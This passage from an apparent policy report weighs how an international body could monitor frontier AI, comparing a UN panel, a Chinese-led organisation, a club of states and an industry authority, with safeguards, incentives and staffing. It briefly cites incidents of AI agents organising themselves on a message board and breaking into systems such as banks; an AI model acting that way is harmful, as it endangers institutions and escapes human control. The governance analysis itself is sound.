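Temporary powers also tend to last. ICAO's 2016 battery ban was an interim measure until a packaging standard was ready. The agency expected the standard by 2018, but the ban was still in force in 2025. A time limit is weak protection if the person who holds the power can extend it alone. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year through 2025.

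### What the safeguards cost in time

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Delay before the first action | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow mandate | Use of the power for trade or politics | None | The body can't act on a danger that nobody listed |
| Public consultation | Rules written only by officials and companies | None if it takes place when governments set the trigger | Companies learn the level early |
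| A second evaluator | False alarms | None if both test at once, about three weeks if one follows the other | Twice the testing |
| Appeal | A mistake about a particular model | None if the restrictions stay in place meanwhile | Lost sales if the company was right |
| A sunset clause | Powers that outlive their reason | None | Protection may end while the danger remains |

Public consultation is the safeguard that depends most on timing. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it binding, which takes months. If CAISI had to do this after a model reached a trigger, it would lose most of the benefit of preparing. Consulting on the trigger and the restrictions together, a year ahead, would give the public more influence than it would have in a crisis and would not delay the response once a model reached the trigger.

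Appeals need their own deadline. A company could have ten days to request a new test by a different evaluator, with a decision two weeks later. Suspending the restrictions during the appeal would add more than three weeks to the 43 days, and every company would appeal. Keeping them in place is fairer if the government compensates companies that win, but the government would then have a financial reason to defend a bad decision.

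Renewing restrictions under a sunset clause should require more than a signature. In the hacking example, governments could renew the restrictions after 90 days only with a new test and a majority vote. Evaluators would have to start the test by about day 110 to finish before the restrictions ended on day 133. If they were late, a single 30-day extension would keep the restrictions from lapsing by accident.

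A narrow mandate has the most serious drawback, because it will have no trigger for a danger that nobody foresaw. Before July 2026, few governments would have thought to write a rule about a thousand test agents organising themselves on a message board. For such cases, the monitoring body could issue non-binding recommendations modelled on the WHO's temporary recommendations, which the WHO can issue at once and which expire after three months unless it renews them. Governments that wanted to make a recommendation compulsory would have to use the emergency powers already in their own laws.

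## Membership, independence and the states that host AI companies

For most frontier models, the emergency powers that matter belong to the United States or China, and most of the information is also in those two countries. A monitoring body that didn't include them would learn little about what happens inside the companies. If they joined and controlled it, the body might learn more but be unable to report anything that embarrassed them.

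An oversight body's access to AI models can depend on the state that hosts the companies. In 2026 the US government blocked American companies from giving the British AI Security Institute early access to new models. The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Britain is a close US ally, so an international body whose members include America's rivals should expect more difficulty.

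Powerful members can also put pressure on a body from inside. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, led a campaign to remove its head, José Bustani. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have opened the country to its inspectors. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A year later the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. He kept his job, even though this contradicted the United States, his agency's largest funder. A body can stay independent under this kind of pressure, but its independence shouldn't depend on the courage of one official.

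### What Washington and Beijing say

The US government objects in principle to global institutions for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected international bodies' efforts to control AI centrally (Axios, 2025). He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the alternative as "real AI sovereignty", which in practice means allies build on American technology.

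Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the US administration would also press other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, ahead of the group's December summit in Miami.

*US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, opposed global standards but saw value in working with other countries on "real-world harms". An international body might therefore get some American cooperation if it began with cyberattacks and other incidents, but probably none if it began by writing standards.

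China is publicly more open to international oversight. In Xinhua's official account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi Jinping said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Irish Times reported that China also accepts oversight within the UN framework. But supporting oversight in general commits China to little, and Xi's statement included no offer of access to a Chinese company's models or records.

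Donald Trump's dealings with Xi have been less consistent than his officials' speeches. In September the two agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Within a week Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation. Yet *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on superintelligence, though the ministry's account described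 no specific safety mechanism.

The incident channel could still be useful because it would connect the two governments with the most information, but its warnings would reach only those two. If a Chinese company's AI agents were attacking banks in Kenya, neither government would have to tell Kenya. A monitoring body could ask both governments to send it a copy of any warning that concerned a third country, which would be a much smaller request than asking for inspections.

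### Four candidates

#### The UN Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The UN Secretary-General selects them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. When the Assembly approved the first members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

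Governments argued over how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. The two sides agreed more easily on limiting technology companies' influence, though four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms. Because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its own rules.

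The panel released its preliminary report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

The panel's main limitation for monitoring is that its mandate is to synthesise existing research. It has no right to ask a company about an unreleased model. Its annual reports are fast compared with those of the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years over each cycle, but AI capabilities can change a great deal within a year. The panel can publish short briefs between reports, but these get less scientific scrutiny.

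#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's project has moved quickly. Twenty-nine states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed at the end of that month, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November. The members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and most of South-East Asia. China was the first to ratify the treaty, on 6 November.

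Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the treaty article by article. The treaty's purposes include addressing AI's risks together, but only in civilian uses. The functions it lists are mostly cooperative, such as matching supply with demand among members, building skills, coordinating standards and supporting open-source software. None creates a duty to report incidents or admit inspectors.

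The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and a Council of all members makes the decisions. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted. With three members, two could hold a meeting. Magliveras warns that the organisation would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

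Members pay annual contributions, and the organisation may accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its purposes. These conditions would be a weak safeguard if the organisation began to examine companies that fund it.

The organisation would be a natural place to discuss shared incident codes with China. But it has no American member, it is based in Shanghai, and the state that founded it hosts the companies it would most need to examine.

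#### A club of willing states

By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call for Control, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These states could set up a monitoring body without waiting for the United States or China. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the Call "echoes" Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body. At least one frontier company might therefore cooperate.

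A club's strongest leverage over AI companies is access to its market. Eighteen heads of state and government have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. If a developer earned $50 billion a year, 30% of it in club countries, losing those customers would cost it $15 billion a year, far more than it would spend on preparing reports.

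But the club's own hospitals and businesses would lose the model too, and the American government might retaliate. The threat is therefore easier to believe before a release, when nobody yet depends on the new model. A club could require the quarterly report before a company could sell its next model there, and leave existing models alone. It would still have little leverage over a company that kept its best model for internal use.

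#### The industry's own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to start a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information and others. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight of the authority, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

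The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency must approve its rules. The planned authority lacks both features. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses most of its business, but an AI developer that left the new authority would lose only a certificate, unless customers or insurers began to insist on one.

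The authority could probably get more data than any of the other candidates, because its members already have it. It is unclear whether the authority would share any of that data with governments.

| | UN Scientific Panel | World AI Cooperation Organization | Club of willing states | Industry authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 individual experts | 38 founding states, including China | Perhaps the 32 states behind the Call | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far |
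| Power over companies | None | None | Whatever members' own laws allow | Not announced |
| Money | UN support and donations | Members' contributions and approved gifts | Nothing agreed | Probably the companies |
| Staff | The experts, with UN administrative help | A secretariat in Shanghai | Could borrow from national testing institutes | Not announced |
| Data on unreleased models | Only what others publish | No duty on anyone to supply any | Some, if host states don't block it | Probably good, but only for its members |

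### Why a reluctant state would supply information

None of the four candidates has a good way to deal with a host state that refuses to cooperate. Researchers have proposed other designs that offer states something they want or threaten to withhold something they need.

#### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Like the IAEA, it would have a mandate both to spread the benefits of the technology and to check that members followed safety rules. It would grow out of the network of government testing institutes, starting with joint evaluations and only later auditing data centres.

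Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held the chips. Governments could use the same incentive at home by letting companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they submitted to oversight.

Offering access to chips in return for inspections would work well on a country that wants chips and can't make them. But countries other than the United States and China account for only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022. The United States designs most of the chips, so nobody can deny them to it. China makes some of its own, smuggles others and already faces American export controls, so its incentive to accept inspections would have to be the relaxing of those controls.

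CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new US restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. If Washington restricts chips regardless of what China does about safety, China can't gain better access to them by admitting inspectors.

Belfield also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous concentrations of compute, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if training became far more efficient or spread across many small sites.

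#### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's regulator enforced an agreed minimum standard, and leave the regulator to deal with companies. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries the chips and other inputs needed to build AI.

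This design requires less of a host state than international inspections of companies would. American inspectors would examine American companies, and international auditors would review the inspectors' work. Source code and test details could stay in the country. Companies would supply information because domestic law required it, and the state would pass that law so that its companies could keep their export markets.

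Aviation shows that outside pressure can lead a state to improve its oversight. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards and lowered the country's rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico recovered its rating in September 2023. Because the penalty fell on the airlines, they had a reason to press their own government for reform.

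In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, found the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies. It never put the United States on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, though it later listed two less powerful countries, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The grey list doesn't depend on one standard, so the cases aren't identical. Still, to enforce its standards against the United States, an AI organisation would have to be willing to find its most important member non-compliant, and its other members would have to be willing to stop buying American AI.

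The United States would probably fail an assessment today, because no federal law requires frontier developers to admit inspectors and the state laws rely mainly on companies' own reports. A workable scheme would need to give partial grades and allow time to improve, so that the country didn't leave after a poor first result.

#### A registry of incidents

In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower international body. It would oversee standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public, Reuters reports. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. A registry would be useful even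 if he is right, because engineers need to know how other people's systems failed.

This proposal comes closest to the "real-world harms" on which the US government has said it might cooperate. A company would have a selfish reason to take part if only contributors received the detailed technical warnings. Basic advice would still have to go to everyone, since withholding it to punish a software company would leave hospitals exposed. The incentive would be weak for a company that thought the embarrassment of reporting its own incident would outweigh the value of anything it learned from others.

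### Whether one body can both assess and enforce

Oweke describes scientific advice to governments as a balance, because the science loses credibility if governments interfere too much, and governments ignore the results if they have no part in it. On the UN's climate panel, governments choose the questions and approve the summary, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Approving those reports has become harder as climate change has become more political, even though they carry no penalties.

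Enforcement powers would put more pressure on the UN panel. If a finding automatically restricted a company's model, the host state would have a reason to dispute every number and lobby over who sat on the panel. Companies that now talk to researchers voluntarily might stop. This is an argument for keeping the panel purely scientific and having another institution handle compliance.

The reply is that one organisation can do both jobs if it gives them to different people. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they found and a board of 35 states decides what it means. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto. Complete separation would also cut the scientists off from the confidential data that inspectors collect, which for AI includes nearly everything about unreleased models.

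The IAEA's weakness is that it acts slowly. Its inspectors reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years, but the board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. If states agreed on triggers in advance, they would avoid much of this delay and would make the political decision before they knew whose company it would affect.

### States without frontier companies

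Most countries host no frontier developer and learn about new models when their citizens start using them. On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, partly to give such countries a say. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 delegates took part. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to finish the work.

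allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that need it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. It might help a government test a chatbot before putting it in a clinic, but it wouldn't oblige the chatbot's developer to answer any questions.

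These countries and the host states want to know different things. A health ministry cares less about the time horizon of an unreleased model than about whether the current one gives safe advice in the language its patients speak. In a brief published the day before the summit, the UN panel said that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

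Global averages can hide this. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of its answers in most languages but 20% in one creole, which accounts for 2% of its use. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. A developer that looked only at the overall rate would see little sign of the risk to the creole's speakers.

Gill said many of these countries lack the capacity to test models that others have developed or to prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. Citing the World Bank, he said there are 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. If the July break-in had hit a hospital in a country without such a team, there might have been nobody to receive a monitoring body's warning.

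Xinhua reports that participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of chips. The same approach would suit testing. A single Caribbean centre could hire a few specialists whom no island could afford alone, and work with speakers of several creoles. It would also help the monitoring body by finding failures that laboratories in London and San Francisco don't look for.

When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. A kill switch would help if a model that Barbados used went wrong, but it wouldn't stop an agent in another country from attacking the bank, because that agent wouldn't be using Barbados's access. To stop such an attack, her government would need a quick way to reach the developer or its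 host state, which a monitoring body could provide.

Both host states are courting countries in this position. China's offer includes 5,000 AI training places, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). The United States instead promotes partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A monitoring body could offer these countries test results in their own languages and early warnings about models they already use, and ask for reports of local incidents in return.

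### Staff, money and tools

Even with good rules, a body can depend on the companies it watches, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruiting them. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered experienced technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half the $400,000 that Anthropic has advertised for entry-level jobs.

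Matching the companies' salaries would cost $24 million a year for sixty evaluators at $400,000 each, which a levy on developers could easily cover. The difficulty is more political, since UN organisations share a common pay scale and member states would probably object to paying a young engineer more than the head of the organisation. The body could avoid this by hiring evaluators through outside institutes. It could also bar evaluators from working for a company for a year after examining it, and pay them during that year.

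Borrowing staff is cheaper than hiring them, but borrowed staff have divided loyalties. The first UN weapons inspectors in Iraq were mostly on loan from governments, which made it easier for American intelligence to use the inspections for spying. When the Security Council replaced that commission in 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees. An AI monitoring body could likewise directly employ anyone who handles confidential data. Engineers on loan from companies could still teach the staff how training systems work, provided they never examined their own employer or a direct competitor.

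Dependence on company software may be harder to avoid. The investigators of the July break-in already relied on AI agents to read the logs, and a permanent body would have far more to read. If the body used a developer's model to examine that developer, the model might miss the kinds of error it makes itself, and the developer might be able to see the body's questions.

The host state could also cut off the monitoring body's access to AI models. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A monitoring body that relied on those models would have lost access to them. It could reduce this risk by running models with published weights on its own computers. But these lag some months behind the best closed models, so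 the body would often be using a weaker model to check the work of a stronger one.
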